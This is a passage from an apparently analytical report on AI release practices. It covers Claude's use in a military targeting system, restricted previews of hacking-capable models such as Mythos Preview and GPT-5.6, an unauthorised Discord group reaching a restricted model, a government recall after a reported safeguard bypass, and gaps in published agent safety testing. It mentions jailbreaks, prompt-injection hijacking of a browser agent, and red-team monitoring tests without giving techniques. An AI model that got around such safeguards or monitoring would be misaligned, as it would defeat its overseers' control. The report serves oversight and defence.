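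OpenAI made the image generator, DALL-E, but under Azure's current terms OpenAI would not see the prompts. If Microsoft had been less attentive, OpenAI might have learned of the abuse only when the images appeared online.

The case also supports Anthropic's argument for watching patterns over time. A bank with zero retention is an attractive target for a thief because its requests leave no text to examine later. The bank might notice a larger bill, but it might notice nothing if the thief used the key sparingly.

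### Claude in Palantir's defence systems

Cloud companies publish their monitoring rules. Anthropic also supplied Claude to American defence users through Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for governments, but much less is public about who could see what in that arrangement.

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help identify and select targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that press accounts citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

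Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). If somebody gave Maven an old record that listed the school as a military building, the software could have processed it as designed. That would leave open whether the design gave people enough time and reason to question the record. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work in parallel, so this rate doesn't prove that anyone hurried, but it makes "a human decided" a less informative answer than it would be for a single strike.

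Amodei's answer is consistent with Anthropic being unable to read its customer's logs, though secrecy or something else could also explain it. Either way, Anthropic could not publicly say whether its safeguards had worked, failed or never come into play. On Bedrock, AWS could in principle look up a suspicious Fable conversation for 30 days. In the Minab case, Palantir or the military would hold any such records, and both have an interest in how people interpret them.

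Anthropic had also sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

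On a commercial platform, a developer is better able to stop misuse if it can update a model, tighten its filters or cut off a customer. A military customer may worry, understandably, that the same powers would let a private company disable military equipment during a war. But a developer that gives up those powers to win a defence contract has only the model's training and the contract terms to prevent misuse, and in this case the customer would not agree to the terms.

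In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. That ruling protects a developer that argues publicly for limits, but is less help to one that wants to keep technical control after delivery. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

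### Inside the model or up to the host

A model's refusals and its resistance to hidden instructions are part of its weights, so they carry over to any platform that runs the same version. A customer who fine-tunes the model can weaken them. Otherwise, the results of launch tests on the bare model should apply fairly well on another company's platform.

Some trained behaviour also depends on information that the model has to be given. OpenAI trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as high risk, and to apply stricter limits when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. In ChatGPT, OpenAI can supply those signals itself. If the homework company ran its app on Astra through Bedrock, the model would have the same training, but somebody would still have to give it the information that the user was thirteen. Snap started supplying users' ages to My AI only after launch.

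Filters, logs, human review and suspensions depend on who runs the service, which can be the developer even on another company's cloud, as with Claude on Foundry. A system card that reports how well a developer's filters performed on its own API is weak evidence about a platform where another company runs different filters.

Developers could check the difference cheaply. Alder's developer, for example, could send the same 200 attack prompts through its own API and through each reseller. If a reseller's filters let through 5% of the prompts that the developer's filters stop, the developer would almost certainly find at least one. It would have to arrange the test with the reseller, which might otherwise suspend the account. To test the monitoring as well, the developer could stage a slow attack across several accounts, without warning the reviewers, and measure how long they took to notice.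 Nobody could run that exercise on a military system without the military's consent.

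## Do limited previews with selected partners make a release safer?

A developer that can't monitor its model on another company's platform can still decide who gets access to it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new model to a short list of organisations first, because the models were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic chose its own list, while the US government had a say in OpenAI's.

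### What a preview can find

Suppose Alder's developer gives the model to 20 companies two weeks before everybody else. Fewer people can misuse it during that time, and the developer knows who they are. The developer also has time to fix faults before they reach the public. If it decides to withdraw the model, taking it away from 20 companies causes much less trouble than taking it away from millions of people.

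If 20 companies each hold 5,000 conversations a day, a two-week preview will produce 1.4 million conversations. A fault that turns up once in 100,000 will appear about 14 times, so somebody should notice it. But the companies are likely to be banks and software firms, so a fault that only a thirteen-year-old would set off may not appear at all. The preview also won't reveal much about whether the safeguards stop criminals, because the developer picked partners it doesn't expect to commit crimes. To test that, the developer has to hire people to attack the model, which it could do without a preview. Trustworthy partners are more useful for finding accidents and for showing where safeguards get in the way of honest work.

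A preview may also add little safety if the new model is only slightly more capable than those already on sale, because people shut out of the preview can do nearly as much harm with the existing ones. It would also add little for a developer that tested thoroughly, allowed a margin for what its tests missed, made its model hard to jailbreak and monitored use. In practice no developer does all of this very well, and a preview helps most when the developer's other checks are weak.

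A developer can add features gradually as well as users, for instance by withholding fine-tuning and powerful scaffolds at first. Fine-tuning is easy to withhold if it runs on the developer's machines. Scaffolds are harder to withhold because customers normally build their own and need only the API. The developer can keep its best scaffold private and use rate limits and monitoring to rule out some of the most demanding ones, but a determined customer will still build some kind of scaffold. A staged release matters most when the developer plans to publish a model's weights, because it can't take them back.

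The case against staged releases had weakened by 2026, at least for hacking. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also admitted in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

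### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many. One vulnerability, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

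Project Glasswing gave the model to organisations that could repair such flaws. Anthropic's 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

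OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Willison (2026) took the danger more seriously in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, although he had harshly criticized the safety of Anthropic's browser extension the year before.

The partners' results support Willison. According to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of that severity, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'.

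Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. If the 62.4% rate holds for the rest, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are that serious.

Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14%. That figure is probably a little low, since some maintainers patch without announcing it and the usual 90 days for a repair had not run out. But several maintainers said they were overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The preview gave defenders a head start in finding flaws, but finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the update. In a joint report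 cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations said they expected attackers to use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that many of the new partners maintain code that other organisations rely on, and that power, water and healthcare had been poorly represented. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

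### Uninvited users

A small group from outside these organisations had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. They met in a private Discord channel, where they gathered information about unreleased models. Bloomberg revealed this on 21 April, after the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped.

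Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor's environment. The group said it acted out of curiosity, and Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for attacks.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) noted that the group still had access when Bloomberg reported the story. So for two weeks, either nobody responsible had noticed these users or nobody had managed to remove them. Anthropic had restricted the model because of what an outsider might do with it, and two weeks is a long time for a capable attacker to have access. Anthropic had vetted the organisations, but a contractor's staff could apparently open a route to the model that Anthropic's own controls did not cover.

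David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must have got in, but his only evidence was how easy this breach was. His point about numbers is sound, though, because a preview for selected companies becomes harder to contain as it grows, even if every new partner is as careful as the first ones. Suppose 50 organisations each give access to 100 people, and each person has a one-in-10,000 chance of letting in an outsider. The chance of at least one leak is about 39%. With 200 organisations, it rises to about 86%.

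### Fable 5 and the Commerce Department

Anthropic had said that before releasing such a capable model to everyone, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable Opus model. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet developed sufficiently robust safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public.

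Fable 5 blocked some high-risk requests about hacking and biology and passed them to the older Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Organisations in the restricted programme could upgrade to Mythos 5 instead. Anthropic later said that its own staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. This testing may well have justified the release, but outsiders could not have known from the 2 June statement that Anthropic would consider its condition met a week later, because Anthropic had never said how strong the safeguards had to be.

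Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Quartz reported that Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice and no workable way to separate users by nationality. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone.

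The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen a demonstration that exposed a few minor, already known flaws, and had found that other public models could discover them without any bypass. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general rule, stop nearly all new releases.

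If Anthropic was right about the other models, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers, for the same reason that a staged release does little when a new model is only slightly better than the old ones. The government may have known of something worse, but it didn't publish its evidence. The recall does support one argument for starting small. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost access that evening. If only a few hundred organisations had been using it, the recall would have disrupted far fewer people, whether it was a mistake or a justified precaution.

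In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users, a few days before it lifted the restriction entirely, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the restriction in a letter on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Mythos 5, the more permissive model, came back first but only to a list of known organisations, so officials seem to have trusted limiting access to those organisations more than they trusted Fable's filters.

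### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. An unnamed source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Holmberg (2026) explained in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that officials feared foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit software flaws that such models find.

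The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer.

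In the same announcement, OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems, including those abroad. It accepted the preview as the quickest way to a broad release while the government worked out the voluntary testing scheme in Trump's June executive order.

OpenAI also had its own reason for a phased release. In its tests, the largest version, Sol, had found bugs and parts of attacks in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but hadn't assembled a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. A preview can help, since partners will connect the model to things the testers didn't have, but twenty companies can try only a few of them in two weeks.

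During the preview, outside experts kept attacking the safeguards, and OpenAI used the partners' feedback to learn whether its filters interrupted legitimate work. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The article gave no results from the government's tests.

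OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies decide the timing themselves. If the official was right, OpenAI could have ignored the request, but doing so would have been a considerable risk two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's models.

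OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the general release, adds a sixth main point to the five in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). According to this point, OpenAI was now taking "a more conservative approach", and Sol's hacking safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. Users whose requests were blocked could easily retry them on a less capable model. Both cards give the same prompt injection scores and the same forecast of how often Sol would break OpenAI's harassment policy. OpenAI seems to have left the model largely alone and changed the safeguards around it, or at least how it described them.

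### Four tests of the two previews

In a limited preview, the developer should restrict access to the selected partners, monitor what they do, and state the condition for widening access. The preview should also leave the developer a real chance to change the release.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Were users really limited? | To about 50 organisations, later about 200, but outsiders got in on the first day | To about 20 companies at the start |
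| Was use monitored? | Not well enough to shut out the Discord group within two weeks | By OpenAI's filters and account reviews, at least on its own service |
| Was there a condition for wider access? | Yes, stronger safeguards, but with no measure of strength | A target of a few weeks, if the government's tests raised no concerns |
| Did a finding change the release? | It changed who joined the programme; the filtered public version was already part of the plan | Possibly, through stricter filters |

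Mythos Preview did the most good, because partners fixed flaws in software that billions of people use. But it was also the leakier of the two previews, and the choice of platforms may have made the leak harder to detect. If AWS's April rule against storing prompts covered Mythos Preview, Anthropic could not have seen what its partners did with the model on Bedrock. GPT-5.6 was also available through Bedrock, so OpenAI may have had the same difficulty.

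OpenAI's preview was better contained but very short. Before it began, Altman hoped for a public release "a couple of weeks later", and the release came almost exactly then. A release that keeps to its original date may mean that the tests went well, or that no finding would have delayed it. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by stating beforehand what would delay the release, such as a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request and that it couldn't fix within a week.

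There is also little evidence that the preview led to the stricter filters. The tenfold figure compares Sol with earlier models, not with Sol as the 20 partners used it, and the summary at the front of the July card doesn't link the change to anything those partners reported. OpenAI was testing throughout the preview and might have tightened the filters anyway. If it published a short list of the faults found during the preview and how each was fixed, outsiders could judge whether previews are worth the delay.

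The two cases together suggest that Anthropic's partners had a head start of about three months to repair their software before a rival model of similar strength went on general sale. OpenAI rated Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits. It gave Sol to its partners 80 days after Glasswing began and released it to the public, with safeguards, 13 days later.

### Verified access for defenders

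Both companies have since made selective access permanent for security work. A filter that stops criminals from writing an attack also stops a hospital's security team from testing whether the attack would work on its own network. The developers therefore offer models with looser filters to people whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI started with a larger group than Anthropic. In April, when only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, OpenAI was adding tiers to a programme for verified users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

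In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and two levels of access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the new model answered 95% of a set of advanced hacking requests in OpenAI's tests. Ordinary Sol answered 1.5%, and the version of Sol supplied to the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, answered 2%. Blue is for defensive tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches, so its low score on offensive requests is probably deliberate. Axios describes the Blue version as free of the outer filters, so the score also suggests that most of Sol's refusals come from training. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Blue as having "system-level safeguards". If it does, the filters may account for some of the refusals.

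Anthropic reorganised its own scheme in October. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* deal with several of the weaknesses that Mythos Preview exposed.

| Tier | For | Who may apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
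| Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | 25 |

The limits on users mean fewer people could let in an outsider. Organisations in the two higher tiers must also confirm that they carry out background checks and use devices they control. Members must let Anthropic or their host keep data unless they already have an exemption, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies. Much of this depends on organisations describing their own security honestly, which a leak like April's would test.

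Members can also pass a model's abilities on to their customers. OpenAI lets companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike put its security models into their products and services, so people OpenAI has never vetted may benefit from the models or, if a product is badly designed, misuse them. Anthropic requires separate approval for each such product. It currently accepts only products that don't let customers give the model instructions or see its raw output, and services in which the member's own staff check the work before delivering it. This is one of the few cases where a developer reviews a partner's product before customers get it. Anthropic aims to decide within about a week, which suggests that similar reviews could be quick enough for other products, such as talking toys.

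### Who waits

Large companies got Mythos Preview first, which made sense because their fixes can protect many people. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its newer partners could affect more than 100 million people. Giving access to a small company that maintains only its own booking system would protect far fewer people.

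But that company still has to defend its booking system, because updates to Firefox won't fix code that the company's own staff wrote. Lindner expects smaller firms to struggle most as attacks become more complex. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools when it had admitted about 200 organisations.

Early access also has commercial value. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners in Glasswing and could learn to use the model while competitors waited. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to join. A company with a government relations department is likely to lobby more effectively than a firm of five people. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like this one.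 Such a body could also choose the participants, which would stop a developer from favouring its best customers.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software received reports of flaws from a model that most of them couldn't use, and had to find time to read the reports and fix the flaws. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source organisations at the start, and in August added a fund of $35 million in usage credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but not for the time maintainers spend reviewing them.

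The October rules help some of those who had to wait. Individual researchers and maintainers can apply for the Defense tier with an identity document, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. The Red Team tier is harder for small testing firms to enter. A firm without an accreditation or a published record of finding flaws must, among other things, have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers. These are sensible precautions against criminals who set up a company to get access, but they also exclude honest new firms.

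### Anthropic's pause

In November 2026 Anthropic went further and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. Amodei disclosed the pause in an essay on 30 November (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It is to last until Anthropic has improved its misuse classifiers, which it had found "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

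This time, a finding changed a release. The condition for ending the pause is as vague as the one for Mythos in April, but outsiders can better judge whether Anthropic has met it. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside the company, with much the same access to models as employees. They could report how often the classifiers fail before and after the improvements.

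A pause by one company doesn't stop people from using another company's model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) answers that good practice spreads, because recruits and customers choose companies that follow it and competitors then copy them. Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring. The embedded evaluators will be a useful test of this claim, since other companies can adopt them without losing sales.

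The pause also applies only to new models. Anthropic and its partners can still give existing models new connectors, larger budgets and permission to act. Developers can cover those changes by previewing individual features, as Anthropic did when it tried its Chrome extension with 1,000 subscribers first. Alder's developer could do the same with the mail connector, as long as some of the first 1,000 users get a lot of junk mail.

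## How much published safety testing covers products rather than models?

Most of the safety tests that companies publish cover models rather than products. At the end of 2025, only four of 30 prominent AI agents had their own system card, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For the other 26, an outsider could at best read about the underlying model and guess how much of that information applied to the product.

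Companies may have tested those 26 products without publishing the results. Suppose the company behind the homework app spent a week testing it for harmful answers, fixed what it found and published nothing. Pupils would be safer, but anyone counting published tests would miss this work. Such counts can show how much testing outsiders can check, but they probably understate how much companies do.

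### Thirty agents and four system cards

The figures for agents come from the 2025 AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues collected 95 candidates, mainly by asking language models for suggestions. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task by itself, make at least three tool calls along the way and be able to change things outside the conversation, for example by editing files. It also needed a large audience or an important developer, such as one valued at $1 billion or more, and people had to be able to use it for general purposes without programming. Thirty agents qualified: 12 chat apps, five agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

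The researchers read public documents and wrote to the companies, but didn't test the agents. They left out evaluations that covered only the underlying model. For 25 of the 30 agents, they found no results from the company's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about outside testing. Nine agents had published capability scores.

The Index has eight safety questions for each agent, such as whether it runs in a sandbox and which risks the company evaluated. Chat apps, which usually wait for the user between steps, had the fewest unanswered questions.

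| Kind of agent | Number of agents | Safety questions with no public answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat apps | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser and device agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

More independent agents need more testing, because a user has fewer chances to catch a mistake. Yet according to the AI Agent Index website, companies had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. One of the 13 is Perplexity's browser, Comet, which carries out a task without stopping for the user's approval. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to hijack it through web pages and links. Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet and no outside testing.

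HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, hired a security firm to test its Breeze agents by trying to break into the system, but it published neither the method nor the results. Such a test can show whether an intruder could get in, but not whether an agent working normally might email the wrong people. HubSpot's customers set up their own agents and can let them run whenever a record changes, without anyone approving each action. OpenAI, which supplies the model, can't see how each customer has set up its agent, and the customer can't inspect the model.

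Half of the 30 agents come from companies other than OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers. Most of these companies build on GPT, Claude or Gemini, although a few, such as IBM and Writer, also train their own models. None of these 15 agents had its own system card. So the companies that publish the most about products also make the models, and partners publish very little.

Even the figure of four is a little generous. It includes Claude Code, but the Index's entry for that product cites a section on misuse of agents in the system card for Opus 4.5, which is a model. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues describe ChatGPT agent as one of only two systems with a dedicated card. The other is Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The number depends on whether a section in a model's card counts as a report on the product.

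Safety frameworks covered 15 of the 30 agents and were easier to find than test results. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer said that these frameworks "sound reassuring" but that developers publish little of the evidence needed to understand the risks. A framework can commit a company to testing, but customers need the results to know whether Comet resists hostile web pages.

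### What developers disclose about use

Outsiders need to know what products are built on a model to judge whether its tests fit them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Companies scored an average of about 41 overall, and 17.8 on the 36 questions about distribution and use.

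Companies' scores varied widely by topic. They scored 75% on explaining protections that partners or users could apply, but 43% on monitoring after release, 29% on who uses the model and in which products, and 25% on usage data. No company gave detailed figures for how much people used its flagship model. So researchers would struggle to find out which products most need checking, even though partners can often find advice on making a product safe.

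The impact of models after release was already the least transparent topic in the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two scores are hard to compare because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the questions, made others stricter and changed the set of companies. Some of the fall is real, since a few companies stopped disclosing some information.

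A company can score well on usage without knowing much about its partners' products, because Wan and colleagues also gave points to companies that admitted they lacked a piece of information and named whoever had it. IBM and Writer, two of the highest scorers, explained that they don't get enough information from the businesses that deploy their models. That is useful to know, but the public still learns nothing more about those deployments.

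All but one of the companies published evaluations of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) both evaluated the risks before release and published the results at release. A single question covers both testing and publishing, so a company that tested in time but published late gets a zero, as does one that never tested. Google got a zero for Gemini 2.5, although it said it had tested the model before releasing it.

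### Three releases in early 2025

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025, and two weeks later Fortune (2025) reported that the model still had no model card. A Google spokesperson said that the company had completed its evaluations before the release and that a report was "forthcoming".

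Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome" when it appeared. One criticism concerned versions that Google fine-tunes for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original. In May, Google released a new version and used one card for both, adding a footnote to tell them apart. The card now called the earlier version "Experimental (03-25)" instead of "Preview", and used "Preview" for the 6 May version (Google DeepMind). A developer who had built an app in April would have needed the footnote to find the right results.

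Calling a release experimental reasonably warns users that it may change, but it's a poor reason to delay the report, since people can misuse an experimental model just as easily. Google could have published its existing results and marked them as preliminary.

OpenAI also released its web research tool, deep research, before publishing the tool's system card. Subscribers to the most expensive ChatGPT plan got the tool on 2 February 2025. OpenAI published the card on 25 February, when it extended the tool to cheaper plans. OpenAI said in the card that it had finished its safety tests, including extra tests of the risks from browsing, and its internal reviews before the first launch.

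OpenAI tested this product, and the card covered the browsing that made it different from the model alone. The delay mattered less than Google's because fewer people had access at first. Still, those subscribers used a new kind of agent for 23 days before outside researchers had any results to check. If the tests were complete on 2 February, OpenAI could presumably have published at least a summary that day.

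OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 through the API alone, without a system card. Fortune reported that the company said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, were more advanced. This argument is fair for the most extreme dangers, because if o3 can't help someone make a biological weapon, a less capable model probably can't either.

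The argument works less well for other risks, because a weaker model can be easier to trick. A test of o3 wouldn't show how often GPT-4.1 follows an instruction hidden in an email, or how it responds to a child who asks about self-harm. GPT-4.1 was also meant for companies building products, and they had the most use for such results. OpenAI then added the model to ChatGPT a month after its release, which widened its audience.

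Google said it had done safety testing on Gemini, and OpenAI said it had done the same for deep research and that GPT-4.1 didn't need a full report. These explanations could all be true, but nobody outside the companies could check them when customers began using the products.

### What the 2026 reports test

The major developers' reports have become much longer since then, but most are still organised around models. In September 2026, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. All three companies have since released newer models.

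OpenAI ran many of Astra's safety tests without its production filters, but it took some of the prompts from real use. OpenAI reports that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests "drawn from production", to attacks by human testers, and, when acting as an agent, to requests for help with fraud or planning a violent attack. Real requests make a model test more like a product test, since they include things testers wouldn't have thought of. But OpenAI can take them only from traffic it can read, so the tests would not include requests from a bank that uses Astra through Amazon.

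Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" (OpenAI). The warning applies to a partner's product, which is a new setting for the model. OpenAI also specified which tests it had constructed after training. This matters because the model can't have learned the answers to those tests during training.

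Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models covers two products, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it describes as the same model in two configurations, with extra safeguards on Fable. Anthropic treated the previous pair the same way in June. It ran its automated test for misaligned behaviour on Mythos 5 and reasoned that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same (Anthropic).

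That inference is reasonable, since trained behaviour mostly carries over with the weights. It also holds for dangerous knowledge, because a filter can only remove abilities. But tests of Mythos can't show whether Fable's filters block the right requests, so Anthropic has to test Fable itself.

The June card also shows how quickly a report can stop matching its product. Anthropic published it on 9 June and revised it two days later. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had changed the safeguards on AI development work described in the first version. It also removed a footnote about how the models behaved under the old safeguards (Anthropic). The weights stayed the same, but the new safeguards passed requests for such work to an Opus model. Anthropic deserves credit for recording the change, which readers might otherwise have missed.

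Model cards can include tests that resemble a product. Digital Applied (2026) summarizes the June card and lists a success rate of 0.41% for hidden instructions in coding work, with attackers who adapted their methods and tried each scenario 200 times. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. These results could be useful to a company that makes a coding assistant, particularly if the assistant uses similar tools, but less useful to the maker of a mail assistant, because attackers can send it messages without access to any code.

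Google publishes its full findings in safety reports and summarises them in model cards (Google DeepMind). The report on Gemini 3 Pro covers how the model might help someone use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and describes its estimates of the harm as "highly uncertain" (Google DeepMind). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) allows for later updates, such as new evaluations "as the model is improved or revised". A new connector in the Gemini app would not change the model so, going by that example, it would not lead to an update of the card.

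Developers publish separate safety test results for some of the features they add. The table lists several, along with products for which Staufer and colleagues found no separate card by the end of 2025.

| Product or feature | Company | Separate safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research | OpenAI | System card, 23 days after the first release |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | System card |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, for coding | OpenAI | System card |
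| Deep Think, a mode for hard problems | Google | Model card |
| Claude for Chrome | Anthropic | Prompt-injection results in its announcements |
| ChatGPT Atlas, a browser | OpenAI | None found |
| Gemini CLI, which works in a terminal | Google | None found |
| Comet | Perplexity | None found |
| Breeze agents | HubSpot | None found |

The Codex card shows what a product report can add. It covers the model's training to refuse harmful tasks and resist hidden instructions, then the sandbox around the agent and the settings that control its internet access (OpenAI). A customer can use this to work out which protections it would lose by running the model in its own software. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) likewise covers a single mode, and refers readers to a technical report on the Gemini 2.5 series for more detail.

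Developers seem most willing to write a separate report when a feature has its own name and launch. Smaller changes, such as a new connector or permission to act without asking the user, can alter the risks just as much but are rarely announced as prominently. Developers' policies mostly let them decide which of these changes need testing.

### How far to trust the counts

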